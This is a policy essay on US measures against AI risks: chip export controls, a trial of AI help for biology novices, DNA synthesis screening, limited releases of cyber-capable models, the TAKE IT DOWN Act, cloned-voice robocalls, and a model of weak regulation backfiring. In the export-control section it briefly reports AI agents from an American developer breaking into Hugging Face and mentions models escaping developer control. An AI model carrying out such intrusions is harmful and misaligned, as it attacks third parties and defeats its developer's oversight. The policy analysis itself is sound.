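Opponents of the controls argue that they push Chinese customers toward Chinese chips and help companies such as Huawei catch up. This has partly happened. After Nvidia's official H20 sales paused, Huawei became China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-made computing power.

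But Huawei has not come close to replacing what Nvidia could supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. If Huawei can use only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

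The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result with deliberately generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made 4 million AI chips in 2027, its output would be about 2 percent of Nvidia's. The think tank supports the controls, but its figures are consistent with Epoch's. They also suggest that much of the controls' effect comes from the less well-known restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment, since without them Huawei could expand to meet the demand that the chip controls create.

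### Did they delay Chinese models?

The evidence here is weaker. Leading Chinese models have trailed American ones by several months, and a shortage of chips is a plausible reason. However, Chinese developers might have trailed without the controls, so the lag does not measure the controls' effect.

Chinese developers' lag is also shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI, which counts chips by where they are located rather than by which companies rent them. If leading developers' training budgets differed by the same ratio, a Chinese developer would be 1.8 years behind if efficiency tripled each year, or about eight and a half months behind if it grew sixteenfold. Both figures are longer than most of the measured lags.

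One likely explanation is that a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. At the speed assumed above, about 1,900 H100s, less than 0.1 percent of China's estimated total, could complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in three months. Scarcity therefore cannot easily stop one well-funded company from training a good model. But failed experiments and larger models need far more chips, so scarcity probably limits how many ideas Chinese developers can test, how large their biggest models are and how many people can use them.

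Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter that MeriTalk describes, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas. If the reports are right, these companies did not have to work with scarce chips, so models released before the November rule are a poor test of what a complete set of controls could do.

A large flow of H200s would have weakened that test further. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation, so the older chips were still suitable for frontier work.

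Critics also argue that a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers more efficient, which would gradually weaken the controls. Kimi K2.5's small training run makes this concern reasonable. But every developer has a reason to save computation, and researchers have not separated the savings the controls caused from those that would have happened anyway. American developers can also adopt published Chinese methods and run them on more chips, so efficiency gains need not close the gap between Chinese developers and the frontier.

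### Did they make anyone safer?

Nobody has measured whether export controls on AI chips reduce the risks they target. Even if the controls delay a dangerous capability in China, the delay prevents harm only if someone uses the extra time to prepare. The controls may also have limited what the Chinese military can do with AI, as the Bureau of Industry and Security intended, but no public study shows by how much.

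The controls are badly suited to preventing small-scale misuse. The open-weight model Kimi K3 can run on 64 specialized chips, while the remote-access rule applies only from about 750 chips. A criminal group can stay far below that limit and does not need to train a model. The controls could still help against criminals indirectly, by delaying the release of the next open-weight model.

Export controls address AI-specific risk even less directly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American developer with legal access to the best chips. An export license does not require anyone to test a model or monitor its agents. The restrictions might make a Chinese model less likely to escape its developer's control, but only by reducing the number of capable models or delaying them, and the developer could respond to the pressure by spending less on safety.

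Another objection is that the United States gives up influence when it stops selling chips, because it could threaten to withhold them if Chinese developers depended on American hardware. IFP, which supports tight controls, replies that Beijing would protect Huawei's home market whatever Washington did. Both China's restrictions on the H20 and the stalled H200 purchases fit that prediction.

The objection is more convincing for rented chips. A data center operator can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, but the US government can't switch off a smuggled server in China. Renting can also give the government information, and ChinaTalk recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers even if the government never blocks them. The November rule requires a license instead of banning all large rentals, so BIS could approve some on condition that the customer test its models for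 dangerous abilities before releasing them. That would give the government some influence over how Chinese developers behave, as well as how many chips they have.

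## Rules against misuse in biology and hacking

Chip controls do little to stop a few people who need only one working model. To prevent deliberate misuse, federal rules can instead target the model or a bottleneck, meaning something an attacker still needs after getting the model's help. Rules for the model can require developers to add safeguards, check who their customers are or limit who gets a release. The bottlenecks differ between biological weapons and hacking. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check the orders. Hackers depend on unpatched software, because an attack on a known flaw fails once the victim has fixed it.

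Biological attacks and hacking both predate AI, but AI adds to the risk. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A rule on AI models can remove only the risk that AI adds, while a rule on a bottleneck in carrying out an attack also works against people who never use AI. The choice between the two kinds of rule therefore depends partly on how much risk AI adds.

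### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The tests did not measure whether a beginner could use a model's answers to do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The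 models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured roughly how much an unguarded model could help.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8 percent. Active Site, which ran the trial, makes the same point in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and considers the individual tasks more informative because more people completed them.

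On those tasks, the AI group did somewhat better. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 versus 62.5 percent) and statistically significant, although excluding dropouts can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

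Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a slight disadvantage and a large benefit. They added this analysis after the trial because so few participants had finished the tasks.

The participants' own experience also suggests that AI was of limited benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

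One possible reason is that laboratory work requires manual skill that people can't learn from a chatbot. Another is that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a study of the participants' conversations by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, reported in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The risk from newer models depends on which reason mattered more, because they may make fewer mistakes but still can't practice for the user. The models in the trial are more than a year old, so its result probably understates how much current models could help.

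Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a safety report from June 2026, is more worrying. Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's judgment of its own model. It concerns groups with money and probably expertise, so it does not contradict a trial of beginners.

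The trial gives a rough idea of how much a safeguard could prevent. Suppose every novice uses AI and it makes success 1.42 times as likely. Then 100 of every 142 successes would have happened anyway, so a perfect safeguard would prevent at most 42, or about 30 percent. That share would be 62 percent at the top of the estimated range and zero at the bottom. These figures describe laboratory exercises rather than attacks, and they leave out people who would not have tried without AI. They still show why safeguards on models cannot be the only protection.

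### Federal policy on DNA orders

A supplier screens an order by checking whether the requested sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Concern about such orders grew after scientists chemically synthesized the poliovirus in 2002. Private companies took the first precautions, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

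Under President Biden's AI order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It required recipients of federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. But suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance.

ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that President Trump ordered agencies on May 5, 2025, to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in his order. While suppliers waited, the old framework expected them, from October 13, 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not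 issued the guidance it had promised, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

The new policy still applies through federal research funding, but it adds outside checks and penalties. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines, from certified suppliers.
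- Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST must write the standards and test both the software and the suppliers.

Regular testing matters because screening software can fall behind advances in biology. In October 2025, a study in the journal *Science* reported that computer tests with AI-designed proteins had exposed a flaw in the software. Screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times. Those fixes depended on researchers who looked for the flaw and warned the companies first.

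Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university that depends on federal grants therefore has a strong reason to supervise its laboratories. A frontier developer has much less to lose, relative to its income, from SB 53's $1 million fine.

Biosecurity experts have given the policy qualified support, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but he found some of its wording vague and expects it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, so nobody can yet measure how much risk it removes.

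### Customers outside the policy

Companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal research money can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. A supplier that also sells to federally funded customers may screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but one that sells only to customers without that money has little reason to pay for screening.

The share of orders that suppliers screen is therefore a misleading measure of how much risk the policy covers. Even if federally funded researchers placed 90 percent of all orders, the policy might cover much less than 90 percent of the risk, because most of those researchers pose no danger and a person planning harm has a reason to avoid screening.

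The policy has other limits. It covers new benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace those already in laboratories. NIST's work depends on available funding, and Endy doubts that this funding is assured. Because this is an executive policy, a later president could change it, as Trump replaced Biden's.

Two bipartisan bills would write gene synthesis screening into law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a program at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197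 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wants the sponsors to merge them and pass one bill early in the next Congress. The merged bill it proposes would cover every supplier, whoever the customer is, and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

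Such a law would have unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for compulsory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups would benefit, because AI developers would share the burden of preventing misuse with another industry, and DNA companies that already screen would no longer have to compete with rivals that save money by not screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the problems lawmakers need to avoid.

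American law does not directly bind a foreign supplier with no American customers. Hopkins thinks that if Congress made screening a condition of selling in the United States, many foreign suppliers might screen because the market is so large. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening rules.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one of many measures. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help during any pandemic, natural or deliberate. These measures limit how many people an attack harms, but they don't prevent the attack.

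### Limited releases for cyber defense

In hacking, developers have tried to give defenders a head start by giving them early access to models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, before similar abilities were widely available. Mozilla was among those with early access (Rescorla 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*).

On September 1, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced plans to widen access and loosen these restrictions through a program called Daybreak. No federal statute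 required either company to limit its release.

Customer checks address a problem with safeguards that treat all users alike. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a model that refuses all such requests also refuses defenders, as Hugging Face found during the July attack. A developer that checks identities can refuse strangers but help a hospital's security team, and can cut off anyone who misuses the model.

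The difficult decision is how many customers to admit. Suppose each organization has a 1 percent chance of letting an attacker use its access over six months, and that these chances are independent. With 50 organizations, the chance that at least one lets an attacker in is about 40 percent. With 500, it is more than 99 percent. A developer can close a compromised account without ending the program, but it may not notice the compromise in time.

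A very short list leaves out defenders who need the most help. Rescorla would give priority to software in critical systems, such as hospitals and power networks, and to widely used open-source software without a large company behind it. Many maintainers of these systems have little money for security. A developer choosing its own partners might prefer large customers, but a federal rule could require it to include hospitals and open-source projects. The voluntary review under Order 14409 lets the government help choose "trusted partners" but does not guarantee them access.

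### Did defenders use the head start?

Giving defenders a head start helps only if repairs reach users before attackers gain the same ability. The useful measure is how many dangerous flaws defenders fix in that time, weighted by how many important systems contain each flaw.

In his July 2026 draft, Rescorla judged that attackers had the advantage and might keep it for some time. Attackers have tools similar to those of defenders and are likely to find many of the same flaws before defenders can distribute repairs. Software maintainers have already received duplicate reports from different researchers using AI, which suggests that the tools often find the same flaws. This overlap also helps defenders if they move first, because each repair is more likely to close a flaw that an attacker would have found.

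The head start in April was short. By mid-June, Anthropic had released the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department's export controls then took off the market. Open-weight models took longer to catch up. If Epoch AI's October estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in hacking also applies to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it around October or November. This estimate is based on an average, not on a test of Mythos Preview itself.

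GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox from repairs that had not yet reached users, which shows that defenders can fail to protect users in time even with early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla may well have closed other flaws because of that access, so the attacks don't show that the limited release failed. But Mozilla is a specialist software maker that can update its users' browsers over the internet. A water utility with old equipment would probably take much longer to benefit from the same warning.

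More optimistic engineers argue that any program has a finite number of defects, so AI tools should eventually help defenders remove them. Rescorla thinks they may be right but expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term. New versions of a program can also introduce new defects.

Developers could instead rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of programming errors. A rewrite can remove many flaws at once, including some that nobody has found. It used to cost too much, but AI is making it cheaper. Engineers used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the memory-safe language Rust in less than two weeks. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is funding a program to automate similar work on older code. The rewritten code may still be insecure, because people cannot easily review so much of it and have to trust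 the AI that wrote it.

Under Order 14409, officials can order a civilian federal agency to repair its computers, but a private hospital may decline the defensive tools they offer. The planned clearinghouse for vulnerabilities could speed up warnings, although the Congressional Research Service cautions that holding so much sensitive information in federal systems would make those systems a more attractive target for hackers. Congress could also set repair deadlines for private operators, but unless small operators have money for staff and equipment, the deadlines would mostly punish them for being unable to comply.

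### Rules on models and rules on bottlenecks

The table compares the three kinds of rule.

| | Safeguards and limited release | DNA screening | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | AI developers | DNA suppliers and machine makers | Software makers and users |
| Effect on attackers who don't use AI | None | Hinders them too | Hinders them too |
| After open models catch up | Covers a smaller share of capable models | Still applies to covered orders | Protects only systems already repaired |
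| Main practical difficulty | Open and foreign models | Suppliers outside the rule | Millions of computers need updates |

Materials can stay hard to get long after the knowledge of how to use them has spread. Rescorla recalls an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon using only published literature. The design did not give them a weapon, because nuclear material was much harder to get than information. DNA screening also works by restricting access to materials, but it is a weaker barrier because biological materials are easier to get than nuclear ones.

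Suppose screening stops 90 percent of dangerous attempts that depend on a DNA order, and better models triple those attempts from 10 to 30 a year. Screening at this physical bottleneck still stops 90 percent, but the number that get through rises from one to three. Limiting a model's release, by contrast, may stop almost none of the attempts once an equally capable open model is available.

Software has no comparable checkpoint, because an attacker does not have to order anything from a supplier that could refuse. Defenders also have to repair each vulnerable computer separately. The case for limited release is therefore strongest when the government also pays for repairs.

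The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends combining measures that reduce the threat, the vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. In biology, these could be safeguards on models, DNA screening and vaccines. Using several measures is more expensive than relying on one, but the others can still work if one fails. Even a weaker measure can be worth having. If a model safeguard stopped 30 percent of dangerous attempts and DNA screening independently stopped 80 percent of the rest, 14 percent would get through, compared with 20 percent under screening alone.

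### Misuse that a rule on American developers cannot reach

Such a rule largely doesn't reach open-weight models already in circulation or foreign developers that do no business in the United States. Rescorla concludes that stopping sophisticated, well-funded attackers from using AI isn't practical, and that governments should focus on limiting the damage this use can cause.

Supporters of model safeguards can reply that many people will use the easiest service rather than the least restricted one. Running a large open model takes money and technical skill, while using a chatbot requires only an account. Hindustan Times has reported attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons research and election meddling, so at least some people try a monitored American service. But a developer sees only what happens on its own service, so it cannot tell from its records what share of all misuse occurs there.

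Suppose 800 of every 1,000 attempts go through American services, and safeguards stop 60 percent of them, or 480. If half of the people blocked get the same help elsewhere, the rule prevents 240 attempts, or 24 percent of the total. That would be a useful reduction in fraud or simple hacking, where harm comes from many small attacks. It would be less reassuring for biological weapons, where one capable group could do more harm than hundreds of amateurs and is more likely to have its own servers.

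A developer that monitors its service can refuse dangerous requests. It can also notice when a customer repeatedly asks for dangerous help and tell the police, who may then investigate what that person is doing elsewhere. A federal rule could require such reports for a narrow set of serious threats. To be useful, the rule would have to exclude the much larger number of students, scientists and security workers who ask alarming questions for ordinary reasons.

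## Federal rules on faked intimate images and cloned voices

Binding federal rules cover AI-made nude images and cloned voices, and both harm people often enough for researchers to count cases. The effects of these rules should therefore be easier to observe than those of rules against rare attacks. So far, however, officials have mostly counted their own actions, such as arrests and warning letters, which don't show whether the harm has fallen.

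### The crime and the 48-hour duty

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The law immediately made it a federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent. It gave websites and apps until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

The Act calls a fake image a "digital forgery". National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) sets out what prosecutors must prove if the forgery depicts an adult:

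- the defendant knowingly published it without the person's consent;
- a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real image;
- it does not show a matter of public concern, or something the person had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially;
- publishing it caused harm, or the defendant meant it to.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image depicts a minor. For images of minors, it is enough that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult can bring up to 18 months in prison, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect*.

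The removal duty applies mainly to public websites and apps that host their users' content. The person in the image must send a signed request that identifies where the image is, states a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and includes contact details (National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026)). The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find copies.

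The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). A platform that ignored 1,000 valid removal requests could owe about $53 million if each counted as a separate violation. The FTC can also pursue companies that state officials cannot. Many platforms are based in another state or country, outside a state's jurisdiction, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

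Removal helps more the earlier the victim finds the image. Suppose an image gets 1,000 views on its first day and its daily views then halve each day, for a total of about 2,000. If the victim reports it after one day and the platform removes it immediately, the removal prevents 1,000 views. If the platform takes the full 48 hours, it prevents 250. If the victim finds the image only after a week, even immediate removal prevents about 16. Late discovery is likely because, as Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) notes, people can hardly know that such an image exists without running a reverse image search. Removal helps more when an image keeps attracting viewers for years or when an employer might find it later.

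### Arrests, seizures and warnings

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude images, sent a fake video of one of them to her co-workers, and threatened to publish fakes to get real nude photos. He also made abuse images using the faces of boys from his community (Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*).

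Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September. The Act's forgery charge carries at most three years, so at least 12 of the 15 must come from crimes that predate the Act: cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act still gave prosecutors a charge for the fake images of adults, which no Ohio law specifically banned.

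The case also raises doubts about deterrence. Local police arrested Strahler early in 2025, and an order barred him from contacting the first woman. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that the messages resumed three months later, and that the woman could see that the fakes looked glossy and mismatched. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether a reasonable viewer would have thought they were real.

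In May 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men. They allege that one published fake pornography of about 90 women, which drew millions of views, and that the other published fake pornography of about 50, including some who were not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted (Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*).

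Officials used the Act against websites for the first time in June, when they seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos. Italian police provided the original tip, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, and French police arrested a man in Nice. A seizure like this can remove more material than thousands of individual requests, although users who saved the files can post them elsewhere.

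The FTC has relied on warnings. It wrote to Meta, Apple, Alphabet, X and other large companies before the removal duty began, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* by NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law. It then warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes (Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*). In late September, the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline (the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). No FTC fine under the Act is publicly known.

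### The missing before-and-after data

No publicly known measurement shows whether the Act has reduced the number of fake intimate images or the time they stay online. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, and no overall removal figures are publicly known.

The available numbers mainly show that the problem is large. In 2025, people and companies sent over 1.5 million tips about AI-made material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to TechSpot's *Ohio man pleads guilty in first case under federal law*. A law firm's summary in Legal 500, a legal directory, includes estimates that users had downloaded nudify apps 483 million times by April 2026 and that 1.2 million children had sexual deepfakes made of them in 2025.

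None of these figures covers a period after the removal duty began, and they measure different things. Tips can rise because a company starts looking harder, and one person may download several apps or never use them to make an image of a real person.

Prosecutions are few by comparison. Beck counted three defendants under the Act by July 2026. If 100,000 people had published illegal images by then, the average sentence per offender would be about half an hour, even if all three defendants got the two-year maximum. State prosecutors add to the risk, and publicity may make offenders overestimate it. But the Act's criminal provisions have probably deterred few people who know how rarely prosecutors use them.

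The Act's criminal ban took effect in May 2025 and its removal duty a year later, which makes the Act easier to study. If platforms released monthly records from early 2025 onward, researchers could look for a change after each date. The records would need to include the number of valid removal requests, how long each removal took and how often the same image reappeared. Regular surveys asking the same questions about victimization would cover images that nobody reported. Researchers could also send platforms test removal requests for images made for the purpose, with the consent of the people in them.

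Even then, the Act's own contribution might look modest, because almost every state had already passed a law on deepfakes.

### Removing images and restricting tools

The Act punishes people who publish images and makes platforms take them down. It does much less about the software that produces them.

| Stage | What federal law does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers a nudify tool | The Act has no general ban on the tool; sites that host images must remove them on request | Selling the tool |
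| Someone makes a fake image | The Act applies only if the person publishes it or threatens to; child abuse laws can apply earlier | Making images of adults in private |
| Someone publishes it | Up to two years in prison, or three for images of minors | Anonymous or foreign posting |
| A platform hosts it | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Images that nobody reports |

In its letters to the 12 nudify sites, the FTC cited the lack of a removal process and stated that the letters were not a formal finding of a violation, according to its published template. A site might therefore satisfy the removal duty by adding a request form and deleting images when asked, while its customers keep making new ones. The FTC also mentioned its general power over unfair practices, which might extend beyond the removal duty, but a court would have to agree.

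A removal form does not protect victims if a criminal runs the site. RadarOnline's *FBI Moves to Seize 'Nude Leaks' Sites* (2026) describes court papers in which investigators allege that one site selling stolen intimate images told victims to send a photo of themselves and identity documents to get material removed. The site allegedly later sold a collection that included copies of those documents.

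Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. Shutting down any one of them would hardly have hindered him, and nobody can recall an image model once people have downloaded it. But a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may try only apps from the app store. Beck reports that San Francisco's city attorney demanded in July that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps. Such restrictions seem most useful against casual offenders, whom federal prosecutors are least likely to pursue.

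Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Users have asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt condemns both the apps and Grok but considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A general image model can make lawful pictures as well as fake nudes, so banning the tool can affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

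The Constitution also limits how early the government can act against users. Cole reports that a federal appeals panel ruled in August that people may possess AI-generated child abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material. Possession can lead to prison in other cases. In September, a Utah man received five years for having digitally altered abuse images on his phone (Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026)).

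### The free-speech objection

Critics mostly accept that the harm is real and object to how the removal duty works. A platform has two days to judge a request, and the law protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image by mistake, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. If it wrongly keeps an image up, it risks a fine. Suppose a platform thinks a request has a 1 percent chance of being valid, and that the FTC would impose the full fine for every wrong refusal. Refusing then has an expected cost of about $531, while removing the post costs almost nothing. A cautious company will therefore delete the post, even if it is news, satire or legal pornography.

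According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, the Act's removal system may also cover more material than its criminal ban does. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, fears that a government hostile to its critics could use the Act to censor lawful speech. A coalition of civil liberties and cybersecurity groups said the Act could also undermine encryption. A service that cannot read its users' messages cannot look for images in them, so it might weaken its encryption to comply.

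Supporters reply that the First Amendment already allows limits on obscenity, child abuse images and speech that forms part of a crime. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) argues that the Act fits within those limits. This argument is strong for the criminal offense, because prosecutors must prove each element to a jury and an ordinary swimsuit photo would probably not qualify. It is weaker for the removal duty, because a company decides quickly and on its own. Congress could reduce this weakness by letting the person who posted an image contest its removal and by penalizing people who knowingly send false requests.

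The Act's benefits are poorly measured, and so is how often platforms wrongly remove lawful posts. An independent sample of removal requests could help measure both, because it would show how many requests were valid and how many of the valid ones platforms met on time.

### Cloned voices and the New Hampshire calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received automated calls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice and urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

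On February 8, 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers who use one generally need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling removed a possible argument that the Act did not cover cloned voices, but it created no new offense.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September under a different rule, which prohibits callers from disguising their number to cause harm. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all the state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The acquittal did not cancel the federal fine, because the FCC does not have to prove a crime.

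The case is therefore poor evidence about the ruling's effect, because the ruling came after the calls and was not the basis of the fine. The settlement with Lingo may matter more for future calls. Robocalls have to pass through phone companies, which can check who their customers are and block suspicious traffic. This makes phone companies a bottleneck, much like the suppliers of synthetic DNA.

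Many voice scams don't use automated phone calls. In November 2026, a Florida man was sentenced to 47 months in prison for taking about $260,000 in cryptocurrency from investors while impersonating a popular online streamer, partly with an AI version of the streamer's voice (Department of Justice, *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison*, 2026). This kind of fraud was illegal long before voice cloning. Newsroom America reported in September that the FTC was considering changes to its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, to address advertising practices that may help impostors find victims.

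### Fraud losses and the effect of the ruling

According to the FTC, Americans reported losing about $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, the year of the FCC's ruling, up from about $10 billion in 2023. Impostor scams accounted for $2.95 billion of the 2024 total. The increase doesn't show that the ruling failed, because the totals include losses to fake investments, online shopping scams and impostors who used only email or text.

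A useful effect could be too small to see in such totals. Suppose scams with cloned voices would have cost $500 million in 2024 and the ruling prevented a fifth of that. The saving would be $100 million, less than 1 percent of all reported losses and far smaller than the $2.5 billion rise from the year before. Many victims also never report the fraud, and those who do may not know that the voice was fake.

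To isolate the ruling's effect, researchers would need to know which scams used a cloned voice and which of those arrived by automated call. They could then compare automated calls, which the ruling covers, with voice scams on social media, which it does not. The FTC and the FBI could start by adding questions about both the voice and the way the scam arrived to their complaint forms. As a check, analysts could test recordings from phone companies' decoy numbers for signs of AI, without relying on victims' judgment.

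## Ways a safety rule can raise risk

The federal rules on faked images and cloned voices may have had too little effect to show up in the statistics. A badly designed rule can even leave people in more danger than having no rule. In the four-factor formula, this means leakage above 100 percent.

### A safety floor that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, presents a mathematical model of one way a safety rule can raise risk. In the model, a developer creates a general AI system with some level of safety. A second company, the builder, adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions, and may make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

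Call the developer's safety level x and the finished product's safety level y. The developer gets a share s of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c and k set the two companies' costs:

**developer's payoff = s·r·y − c·x²**

**builder's payoff = (1 − s)·r·y − k·(y − x)²**

Because of the squaring, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. If r, c and k all equal 1 and the companies share equally, the payoffs become y/2 − x² and y/2 − (y − x)².

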